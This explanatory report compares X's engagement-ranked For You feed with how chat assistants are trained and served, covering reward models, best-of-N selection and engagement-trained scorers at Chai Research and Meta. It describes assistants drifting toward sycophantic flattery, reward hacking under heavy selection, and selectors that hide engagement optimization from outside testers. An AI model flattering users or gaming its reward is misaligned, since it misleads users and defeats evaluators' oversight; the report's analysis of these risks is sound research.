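# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems as a Template for AI Assistants

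## How a ranked feed and a chat assistant are built

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. The feeds of X, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok are recommender systems. They rank what other people have posted, largely by engagement, meaning observable use of a product, such as clicks, replies, reactions, time spent, messages sent and return visits. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok instead writes new text in answer to a message. But the companies that run assistants also see how very large numbers of people react to that text, and can use those reactions to decide how the assistant will write in future. Feed companies have used reactions in this way for well over a decade, so their experience may hold warnings for assistants.

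How far the warnings about ranked feeds apply to chat assistants depends on how closely the parts of the two systems resemble each other. X's feed is the easiest to examine because the company has published much of the code behind its main timeline, For You.

### One request through X's For You feed

When someone opens X, the app requests a new timeline from a service called Home Mixer. The service can't examine every post for each request. In March 2023, the company, then still called Twitter, wrote on its engineering blog that users posted about 500 million tweets a day, and that the process of building a timeline ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average. Each run used 220 seconds of processor time. The system therefore narrows the pool of posts with methods that need little computation, then applies more demanding methods to the posts that remain.

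Candidate generation, the first stage, narrows the available options to a manageable set before ranking. In 2023, Twitter selected about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions at this stage, partly based on users' reactions. For posts from accounts the user follows, it relied mainly on Real Graph, a model that predicts how likely two users are to engage with each other, and included more posts from authors with higher scores. For other accounts, one method selected posts that had drawn reactions from people the user follows or people with similar interests. It supplied about 15% of the home timeline. A larger share came from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent users and posts so that similar ones lie close together. One of these, SimClusters, sorted users and posts into 145,000 communities, which ranged from a few thousand members to hundreds of millions. A post was linked to a community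 when its members liked it.

Ranking means scoring the candidates, usually from predicted user reactions, and ordering them by score. The usual reference for separating retrieval from ranking is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), in which Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described two neural networks at YouTube. The first narrowed millions of videos to hundreds. The second scored those hundreds by estimated watch time, using much more information about each video. Search engines had long retrieved first and ranked second, and the YouTube engineers acknowledged drawing on that approach, but modern feeds are based on their version. *Gryphon* (2026), which proposes generating and scoring items in one architecture, still cites the YouTube paper.

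Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, audited the code that X released in September 2025 and traced a single post through it. By then Home Mixer was gathering about 1,700 candidates. The post they traced is a reply by someone who has a paid blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow. A component called tweet-mixer, which merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, fetches the reply. It passes the first filters if it is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and is new to this viewer. Other services then add the author's checkmark, a similarity score between viewer and post and, if X has switched this part on, labels from Grok, X's language model.

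Next a ranking model estimates 15 probabilities, one for each kind of reaction: that this viewer will like the reply, answer it, repost it and so on. The system combines them into one number,

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that X assigns to that reaction. This is objective blending: combining several predictions or goals into the one quantity that the system optimizes. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line here. Estimating $p_k$ is forecasting, and data can show the forecast to be wrong. Choosing $w_k$ is the platform's judgment of what a reaction is worth, and no amount of data on clicks will settle it.

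The system then applies several multipliers to the score. With the default values in the 2025 code, it multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the reply comes from an account the user doesn't follow, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56%. An original post from a followed account with the same predicted reactions would avoid both reductions. Four more filters, if X has turned them on, then remove posts that Grok has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

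The last step is mixing. Home Mixer inserts the output of about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggested accounts to follow, among the ranked posts at positions fixed in the code. An advertisement does not need more predicted likes than the surrounding posts to appear.

The system records what the viewer does next. In the repository, X lists a real-time stream of user actions and a service that supplies explicit signals, such as likes and replies, and implicit ones, such as profile visits and clicks. In this report, a user signal is any such reaction recorded during use. The system reads these signals as the viewer's history when it handles later requests, and they also serve as training data. Twitter wrote in 2023 that it trained its ranker continuously on users' interactions with tweets.

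They also affect which version of the feed is kept. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. With enough users, the groups differ systematically only in the version they see, so differences in behavior can be attributed to the version. Bekavac and Mayer found support for such tests throughout X's code, in named settings whose values can differ between experiment groups.

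### From the 2023 code to a Grok-based ranker

X has replaced large parts of this pipeline since it first published the code. In the March 2023 version, a simple statistical model narrowed down the candidates and a neural network of about 48 million parameters scored the rest. The network used thousands of features (facts engineers had chosen to compute about the post, its author and the viewer) to predict ten kinds of reaction. X also wrote some of its preferences into the code as plain multipliers. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

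The September 2025 update was a single change that added 65,319 lines. The checkmark multipliers were either gone or in code that no longer ran, though the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model. The main new feature was a set of 13 Grok labels for each post, including scores for spam, low quality and "slop". Grok labeled posts in this version, while another model still ranked them. The release also contained a second ranker named Phoenix, which was off by default.

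Phoenix took over in January 2026, at least in the published code. X released a rewritten system in a new repository that month. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the release to January 20, ten days after Elon Musk promised it within a week. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, hosts the official repository, x-algorithm. Phoenix now does both jobs that the YouTube engineers had separated, using a different model for each.

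For retrieval, one network turns the user's features and history into an embedding, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. For ranking, Phoenix uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which processes a sequence and learns how much each element matters for interpreting the others. Here the sequence is the user's record of likes, replies and shares, followed by the candidate posts. According to the repository's README, as updated in May 2026 (X, 2026), the candidates cannot affect one another inside the model, so a post gets the same score whichever posts are scored alongside it. The README lists 15 predicted reactions. Eleven are reactions such as replying, expanding a photo or lingering on the post, and the other four are marking the post as not interesting, muting the author, blocking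 the author and reporting the post.

X writes there that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers no longer tell the ranker which facts about a post are relevant, which is a real change. But the same document lists a dozen hand-written filters, a rule that lowers an author's score when they appear repeatedly, and an adjustment for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X rebuilt the part that predicts reactions, but it still scores posts with a weighted sum of those predictions.

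X has kept changing the code since. The May update added a module for placing advertisements and a small trained model that outsiders can run. In August X published the filter code and, as Li and Gao note, the ranking weights; Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, also describes a new settings page where users can see how the ranking system has treated their account. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), which brings the company back close to what YouTube was estimating ten years earlier. In early December Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest release, counted changes to 211 files. Any description of the feed therefore applies only to the time it was written, and the published code may not match what X runs on a given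 day.

### One message through an assistant

Developers have published training methods and some of their prompts, but rarely the complete serving code of a working assistant, so it is easier to outline the general path of a message than to trace it through any one product. Suppose a user pastes in a business plan for a bakery and asks whether she should quit her job to open it.

The reply depends mostly on training done months earlier. In pretraining, the developer trains a large neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue nearly any document. Given the bakery question, it might produce an answer, or it might continue with three more questions of the kind people post on business forums.

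Post-training is the training that turns such a model of text into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of good replies, which the model learns to imitate. Then comes a step that matters more for the comparison with feeds. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, together with a judgment of which is better, and uses them to train a reward model: a model that scores an assistant's reply and whose scores serve to select replies or train the assistant. In the standard version the reward model gives each reply $y$ to a message $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts those numbers until they account for the judgments as well as possible under the rule

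$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If reply A scores 2 points higher than the other reply, it has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

The assistant then practices. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximize is

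$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant under training, $\pi_{0}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities for replies differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited range of replies and can give undeservedly high scores to replies far outside that range.

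A reward model may learn from the judgments of paid raters, of another AI model that applies written principles, or of users, who press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer or run the program instead. Training on users' ratings makes an assistant more like a feed. If people who ask about their bakeries tend to reward encouragement, a model trained on their ratings can learn to encourage. The general fault is called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

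When the bakery question arrives, training is over and the model's parameters are fixed. The application assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on tone, rules and available tools. SpaceXAI has published the prompts it uses for the Grok assistant. If the product has a memory, the application then adds notes from earlier conversations, for example that the user has two children and dislikes long answers. The current conversation comes next, ending with the new message.

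The model then produces the reply by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a warm answer in one run and a skeptical one in another. Some systems use this variation in a method called best-of-N, which generates N replies to the same message and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Separate safety models may also check the message and the reply, and the text appears on the screen as the model writes it.

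The application can then log what the user does. She may click thumbs up or thumbs down, ask for a new version, copy the text, argue, or close the window and come back the next day. These user signals are all hard to interpret. For example, she may send a second message because the first answer interested her or because it didn't answer her question.

In the last step, developers decide whether to release the next model. They run the candidate through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks. They may also run an A/B test, giving the candidate to a random share of users and the current model to the rest. The comparison might center on retention, the share of users who come back after a stated number of days. A careful team also tracks guardrail metrics and holds back the candidate if any of them gets worse, even if the main metric improves. The test measures how users behaved, and people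 at the company decide how much weight to give the results relative to everything else they know about the model.

### Where user reactions enter

User reactions can affect a ranked feed or a chat assistant while it is serving a request, during training, and at release. The two systems differ most at the first two stages.

A like on X can affect the next timeline without retraining, because the ranker's input includes the user's recent history. A thumbs-down in a chat assistant normally doesn't affect the rest of the conversation, but what the user writes does. If a user says the assessment of her bakery was too harsh, her complaint becomes part of the model's input, and a gentler answer becomes more likely. Memory can extend this effect to later conversations.

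A feed's ranker can't be trained without user reactions, because its whole task is to predict them. Every post on a screen yields another training example, including the posts that people scroll past. An assistant can go through all of post-training without a single user signal. The developer decides whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or return visits enter its reward model, and two products that look the same from outside can differ on this. X's ranker estimates what a particular viewer will do, while an ordinary reward model estimates which reply its judges would prefer and usually has no information about the person asking.

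The table below pairs the layers of the two systems as a comparison to be tested, without implying that anyone copied assistants from feeds. The documented borrowing at X went the other way, with the company adapting the transformer in its feed from Grok-1, a language model. Meta is heading in the same direction. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps. Some rows also fit better than others. Logging and A/B tests are nearly the same practice in both systems, but candidate generation matches loosely, because a feed retrieves existing posts and an assistant may write only one reply.

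| Layer of the feed | Counterpart in an assistant | Where user reactions act in the feed | Where user reactions act in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's history of likes, replies and shares | The conversation so far, and memory | Serving | Serving, mostly through what the user writes |
| Candidate generation: some 1,500 to 1,700 posts | Sampling of one reply, or of N replies | Serving and training | Serving, through the conversation and memory; training, if the developer uses user signals |
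| Prediction of each reaction | Reward model | Serving (history as input) and training (reactions as the thing to predict) | Training, if the developer uses user signals; in best-of-N, the trained scores also act during serving |
| Objective blending: the weighted sum | Balance among several rewards in post-training | Release, when test results inform the choice of weights | Training, if one of the rewards comes from user signals; release, when test results inform the balance |
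| Filters | System prompt rules and safety models | Serving, through blocks, mutes and posts already seen | Serving, where users can set their own instructions |
| Mixing in of advertisements and account suggestions | Suggested follow-up questions and other additions around the reply | Varies by module | Varies by product |
| Log of user actions | Log of thumbs, regenerated replies and continued conversations | Supplies serving, training and release | Supplies training and release, if the developer uses it |
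| A/B test of a new ranker or new weights | A/B test of a new model or system prompt | Release | Release |

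## Generating several replies and choosing one

If a company wants its assistant to choose among candidate replies, as a feed chooses among posts, the model has to write those replies first. When the user asks about her bakery, the system might generate four answers and show her only one.

Some early social chatbots chose from a mix of stored and newly generated replies. One was XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), XiaoIce gathered up to 400 replies from past conversations, up to 400 sentences from sources such as public lectures and news articles, and up to 20 new replies from a neural network. The total of up to 820 candidates per message is about half the number of posts that X's feed considers. A ranker scored the candidates, and the system picked at random among those above a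 threshold. The ranker learned from examples labeled 0 if the reply was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would help keep it going and 2 if it would "drive the conversation". The team tested changes on live users, and one of its usual measures was the number of turns per session.

Google's LaMDA wrote its own candidates. Its engineers, as they explain in *LaMDA* (2022), first discarded replies with a low predicted safety score and then ranked the rest by

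$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

This is a weighted sum of predictions, like the one in X's feed, but the predictions were based on crowdworkers' labels, and none of them predicted a user's reaction. The method works with any scorer, so its effect depends on what the company trains the scorer to reward.

### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Best-of-N gives the user whichever of N sampled replies a reward model scores highest, without changing the weights of the model that wrote them.

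Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that this procedure delivers a particular reply $y$ to a message $x$, assuming that no two replies have the same score:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^N - F^-(y \mid x)^N$$

Here $F$ is the probability that a single raw reply scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the N candidates scores higher than $y$. The second subtracts the cases where they all score lower, so $y$ isn't among them. If the model writes a reply 2% of the time, then at N = 4 the user sees it about 8% of the time if it has the highest possible score, and practically never if it has the lowest. Selection can make a reply at most N times as likely, and it can't produce a reply that the model never writes.

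The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence, which also appears in the training penalty described earlier. Here it is the average, over delivered replies, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made them. Let $u$ be a reply's rank, from 0 for the worst raw reply to 1 for the best. Raw replies are spread evenly over that range, while the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density gives

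$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or about 0.64 nats at N = 4, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That corresponds to delivered replies being, in a geometric average, 1.9 times as likely as before.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model has many possible replies and each is improbable, as with long answers. If the model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large N gets.

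One trait can change a lot even when the overall divergence is modest. Suppose 10% of raw replies flatter the user and the scorer always ranks a flattering reply above a plain one. The user then gets a plain reply only if all N candidates are plain, so the share of delivered replies that flatter is $1 - 0.9^N$.

| N | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Delivered replies that flatter |
|---|---|---|
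| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99.9% |

Real scorers are less consistent than this. If flattery decided only half of the selections and had no effect on the rest, the share of flattering replies at N = 4 would be 22%, still more than double the raw rate. The method can also suppress flattery. If the scorer always ranks plain replies above flattering ones, a flattering reply is chosen at N = 4 only when all four candidates are flattering, or once in 10,000 messages.

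Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. For any trait $g$ of a reply, best-of-N changes its average by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the reply's rank and the covariance is taken over raw replies. In the flattery example this comes to 24 percentage points at N = 4, the step from 10% to 34%. The sign depends on whether the trait tends to occur among the highest-scoring replies, and if raw replies never vary in the trait, selection has nothing to act on.

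To test whether real scorers rate agreement above correction, the same researchers took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then ran best-of-N with ordinary, unprompted replies. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others. These are general-purpose reward models, so a scorer can reward flattery even if nobody designed it to hold users' attention.

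### What Chai Research did

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In March 2023 it published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an unusually open account of best-of-N with a scorer trained on user reactions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then added a selector without retraining the chatbot.

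The scorers were versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Chai trained them on pseudo-labels, which software derives from users' behavior so that nobody has to rate replies by hand. Each of the three kinds of label used a different test for whether a reply was engaging: the user sent at least a set number of further messages, did not press the button for a new version, or gave the reply enough stars out of four. The company wanted retention, but retention is hard to attribute to a single reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives the same warning about very long-term signals.

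Most tests ran for about twelve hours and compared the chatbot with and without a selector. Chai trained scorers on between 62,000 and 24 million examples. With four candidates per message, each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, and the gain reached about 50%. A scorer with ten times as many parameters added only about 5 points. Training examples accumulate as people use the app, so companies that already have many users have an advantage.

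Going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by about another 14% but quadrupled the cost of generating replies. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when an artificial delay of one second was added. Chai stayed at four candidates.

In the most informative test, Chai split new users into groups and compared three scorers with no scorer over thirty days. Each group in its retention tests had at least 10,000 users.

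| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scorer that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so optimizing one measure was a poor way to raise another, even though both measure engagement. The retention figures have error margins of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows looks real, but the gap between the last two may be due to chance.

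Scorers trained on star ratings worked less well. Those that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%, and one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Users gave 84% of rated replies the full four stars, so the scorers had little to learn from.

The headline figures are increases of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. The abstract says that the first "translates to" the second, but the scorer that produced the retention increase lengthened conversations by only 17% in the same test. Both figures are relative, and the researchers don't give the underlying retention rates, so a 30% increase could mean going from 10% of users to 13%, or from 1% to 1.3%. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in several places where a number should be.

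Chai didn't measure whether any of this was good for users. The researchers assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk longer and come back. They didn't ask users whether they were glad of the time they had spent, or track effects on mood, sleep or other relationships. They also didn't report how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so the paper doesn't show whether the selector favored wit, flattery or cliffhangers. The length figures leave out the longest conversations because a few of them made the average unstable. Chai counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, although on one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations ran past 500.

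### A selector with its own goal

Chai also used its scorer with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Replacing the original chatbot with Pygmalion added about 17 points to the gain in conversation length, and the scorer added about 37 points with either chatbot. A scorer like this is separate from the chatbot, so a company can reuse it when it changes models.

So a company can train a model without rewarding it for influencing users, then serve it through a selector that favors replies that do influence them. Chai's system came close to this. Its chatbot had learned to predict the next word in works of literature, and a separate scorer, as small as one-fiftieth of the chatbot's size, favored replies that kept people talking. Such a company could truthfully state that it doesn't train its chatbot on engagement. An outside tester who had the model's weights, or who used an interface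 without the selector, would find nothing wrong. In the flattery example, the tester would find flattery in 10% of replies, while users would get it in 34% or 81%. A fair test has to sample replies with every selection step running.

Companies have published little about whether today's general assistants work this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, mentions that techniques related to best-of-N are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which spend extra computation on each answer, but doesn't specify what scores the candidates. People pay for those tiers largely to get hard questions right, so I would guess that the scorer is more likely to be trained for correctness than on user reactions. The documented cases of selection by user reaction come from social chat products.

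### How much selection is too much

A scorer's ratings contain errors, so picking the highest-scored reply favors replies that the scorer has overrated. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-N the true quality of the delivered reply can change direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a peak and then decline while the score keeps rising. They call the last pattern reward hacking, a term for raising a measured reward in a way its designers did not intend.

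The researchers also produced this effect in experiments. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained much smaller scorers to imitate its judgments, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. They then applied the scorers to 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. In some runs, true quality peaked and then fell. They propose finding the peak and stopping there, which requires a sample of replies whose true quality is known.

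Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favorable to the method. Earlier theorists judged it by the average true reward and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block judge it by how often the chosen reply beats a comparison reply, which is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that holds back replies the original model was unlikely to write, and prove that its performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

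Neither remedy helps if the scorer accurately predicts the wrong thing. Choosing N well requires measuring the desired outcome separately from the score, which is possible for a mathematics answer. At Chai, conversation length was both the goal and the measure, and it was still rising at N = 16. If users had been worse off, the company's data would not have shown it.

### Moving the selector into the model

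Chai's researchers also planned to alternate between fine-tuning the chatbot and the scorer on the latest conversations. The standard technique for fine-tuning the chatbot this way is rejection sampling, in which the developer generates and scores several replies, as in best-of-N, then trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. LaMDA's engineers had already done something similar with existing text. They used their scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 and fine-tuned the model on those, so the same scorers selected its training data and chose its replies in use.

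*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents the full cycle for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each message in a set that users have sent, Meta picks a suitable model, generates several replies, scores them and keeps the best one if it passes a threshold. The kept replies become training data for the next version, and Meta rebuilds the collection from recent traffic each time. Meta serves only 70-billion-parameter models, but some of the replies they train on come from models with 405 billion parameters.

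The main scorer learned from trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. A second scorer predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and a third predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Meta used these two only to help rank candidates for the training set, because it found them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

Over-optimization can happen in training as well. For version 12, Meta pushed reinforcement learning against its reward models harder than before. On user traffic, the reward model rated the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%, and use per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. This limit protects engagement, because that is what the A/B test measures.

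Other researchers have tried to train models to reproduce best-of-N more exactly. *BOND* (2024) trains a model so that a single reply follows the same distribution as the winner of N. The procedure can then be repeated on the new model, and *Faster WIND* (2024) aims to reduce the computation this takes. Each round multiplies the effective number of candidates. In the flattery example, one perfect round at N = 4 takes the model from 10% to 34%. A second takes it to 81%, the same as one round with 16 candidates, and a third to 99.9%. Cost and delay kept Chai at four candidates per message. A company that trains on the winners has the expense of extra candidates only during training, and then serves one reply at normal speed.

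*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, keeping the selector in use and training the model so that the selected reply is good. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with BOND, in which the model has to do well without a selector. Even the developer of a model trained for use with a selector learns little from testing the model alone.

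In X's published code, an outsider can find the step that scores posts and see which reactions count. Once a company has trained an assistant to write the replies its selector would choose, the serving code may contain only a call to one model that writes one reply. To detect the selector's influence, someone would have to compare the model's behavior before and after that training, and people outside the company rarely have both versions. The training is also harder for the company to undo. Chai could have restored its original chatbot at once by removing the scorer, whereas Meta would have to return to an older version or train a new one.

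## Models that predict how users will react

A scorer can shape an assistant's replies by choosing among them or by supplying the reward in training, and in both cases the effect depends on what the scorer has learned to predict. X's ranker predicts 15 reactions to a post separately and adds them up with weights. Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A company can train the same kind of predictor on an assistant's replies. An ordinary reward model instead learns from comparisons between replies. This difference explains several of the problems Meta had when it tried to learn from its users' heart and thumb reactions.

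### Learning from single reactions and from comparisons

Suppose a company has logged a message, the assistant's reply, and whether the user pressed a heart. Let $s$ be 1 if she did and 0 if she didn't, and let $p$ be the probability of a heart that the model predicts. Training adjusts the model to minimize the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

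Only one of the two terms counts for each reply. If the user pressed the heart, the loss is $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A prediction of 1% gives a loss of 4.6 in this case, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 50%. If the user didn't press the heart, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Over many replies, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the output is the same kind of forecast as X's $p_k$.

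For paired preferences, each training example has one message $x$ and two replies, and someone has judged $y_c$ better than $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

The fraction is the preference probability given earlier for reward models. Training therefore raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen reply is 2 points ahead.

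Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so anything that depends only on the message or the user adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Cross-entropy on single replies doesn't cancel these effects, so a model can lower its loss by recognizing conversations in which users give hearts almost regardless of what the assistant writes.

For example, suppose half of all messages are role-play and half are requests for images, and users put a heart on one role-play reply in 200 but only one image reply in 2,000. A model that recognizes role-play but ignores the reply would still score a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would give any two replies to the same message the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

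Reactions are easier to predict for feeds than for assistants because feed logs contain more comparisons. X's log records which posts a viewer liked and which ones the same viewer scrolled past a few seconds earlier. An assistant usually writes one reply per message, so its log rarely contains a user's reactions to different replies to the same message.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, tests how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without comparisons. The researchers took a public Anthropic dataset of paired judgments, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if it was the accepted reply and 0 if it was the rejected one. A model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This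 supports the loss function used for single replies, but it is weaker evidence for training on heart reactions. The replies were kept at random, so no type of message had more positive labels than another, whereas users give hearts much more often in some conversations than in others.

### How Meta chose the heart

To train Meta AI, the company's general assistant, on user reactions, the same researchers looked for a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes".

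To compare three signals, the researchers calculated the share of each new user's first-day replies that received each one, and checked whether the user was active again between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several factors at once, and controlled for factors such as how many prompts and image requests the user made on the first day.

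| Signal on the first day | Odds ratio for retention, per 10-percentage-point increase |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds are the chance that a user returns divided by the chance that she doesn't. If 30% of users return, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to 31.6%. An increase of ten percentage points is huge, though, because users put hearts on only about 0.1% of replies. If the relation were causal and also held for small changes, doubling that overall share to 0.2% would raise the odds of retention by less than a tenth of a percent.

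There are good reasons to doubt that the link between hearts and return visits is causal. The regression compares different users, but training on hearts changes the replies that users get. People who like the assistant on their first day probably press more hearts and also come back more, and they might have done both even if the replies had been somewhat worse. Hearts are also more common in certain uses, including bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone looking for company has more reason to return the next week than someone converting a recipe to metric units. Controlling for the number of prompts removes only part of these differences.

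Even a causal link would only connect hearts to retention, which is another measure of engagement. Suppose the assistant gives the bakery owner a warm and overconfident answer. She may press the heart and return daily for a month to plan a business that will fail. A user who is talked out of a bad plan in one conversation may have no reason to come back. In Meta's analysis, the bakery owner counts in favor of hearts. To find out whether hearts track benefit to users, the company would have needed a separate measure of how they fared, such as their own judgment some weeks later. The researchers do call the heart a practical proxy and don't claim to optimize true satisfaction.

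### What the heart model could predict

Meta trained its model for predicting hearts on a million examples, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a million replies would include only about 1,000 with hearts. Without a correction, a model trained this way overstates the chance of a heart, but it can still rank replies.

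The first of two tests of the model used 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The two replies came from different conversations, so part of that figure may come from recognizing conversations in which people give hearts, as in the role-play example.

The second test is more convincing. The researchers ran ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the heart model's scores for each version, and compared the averages with changes in how often users reacted with a heart in Meta's live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Every version got the same prompts, so only the replies could make the scores differ. Ten versions is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.8.

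The heart model predicted hearts well, but the researchers found it poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data for such cases helped very little, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

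The result is also limited because Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts. A correlation among such versions is weak evidence of what happens once training rewards the score itself. When Meta did train on the score, the version with the most weight on hearts started saying goodbye for no reason.

### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, were more wary of these models. They tried predicting five signals: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback. They kept only the models for continuation and thumbs-up, which had performed most reliably. In a small study, the two models' rankings of chatbot versions largely matched those of the team's preference model, a reward model trained on annotators'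 comparisons. But the team found four biases that made such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

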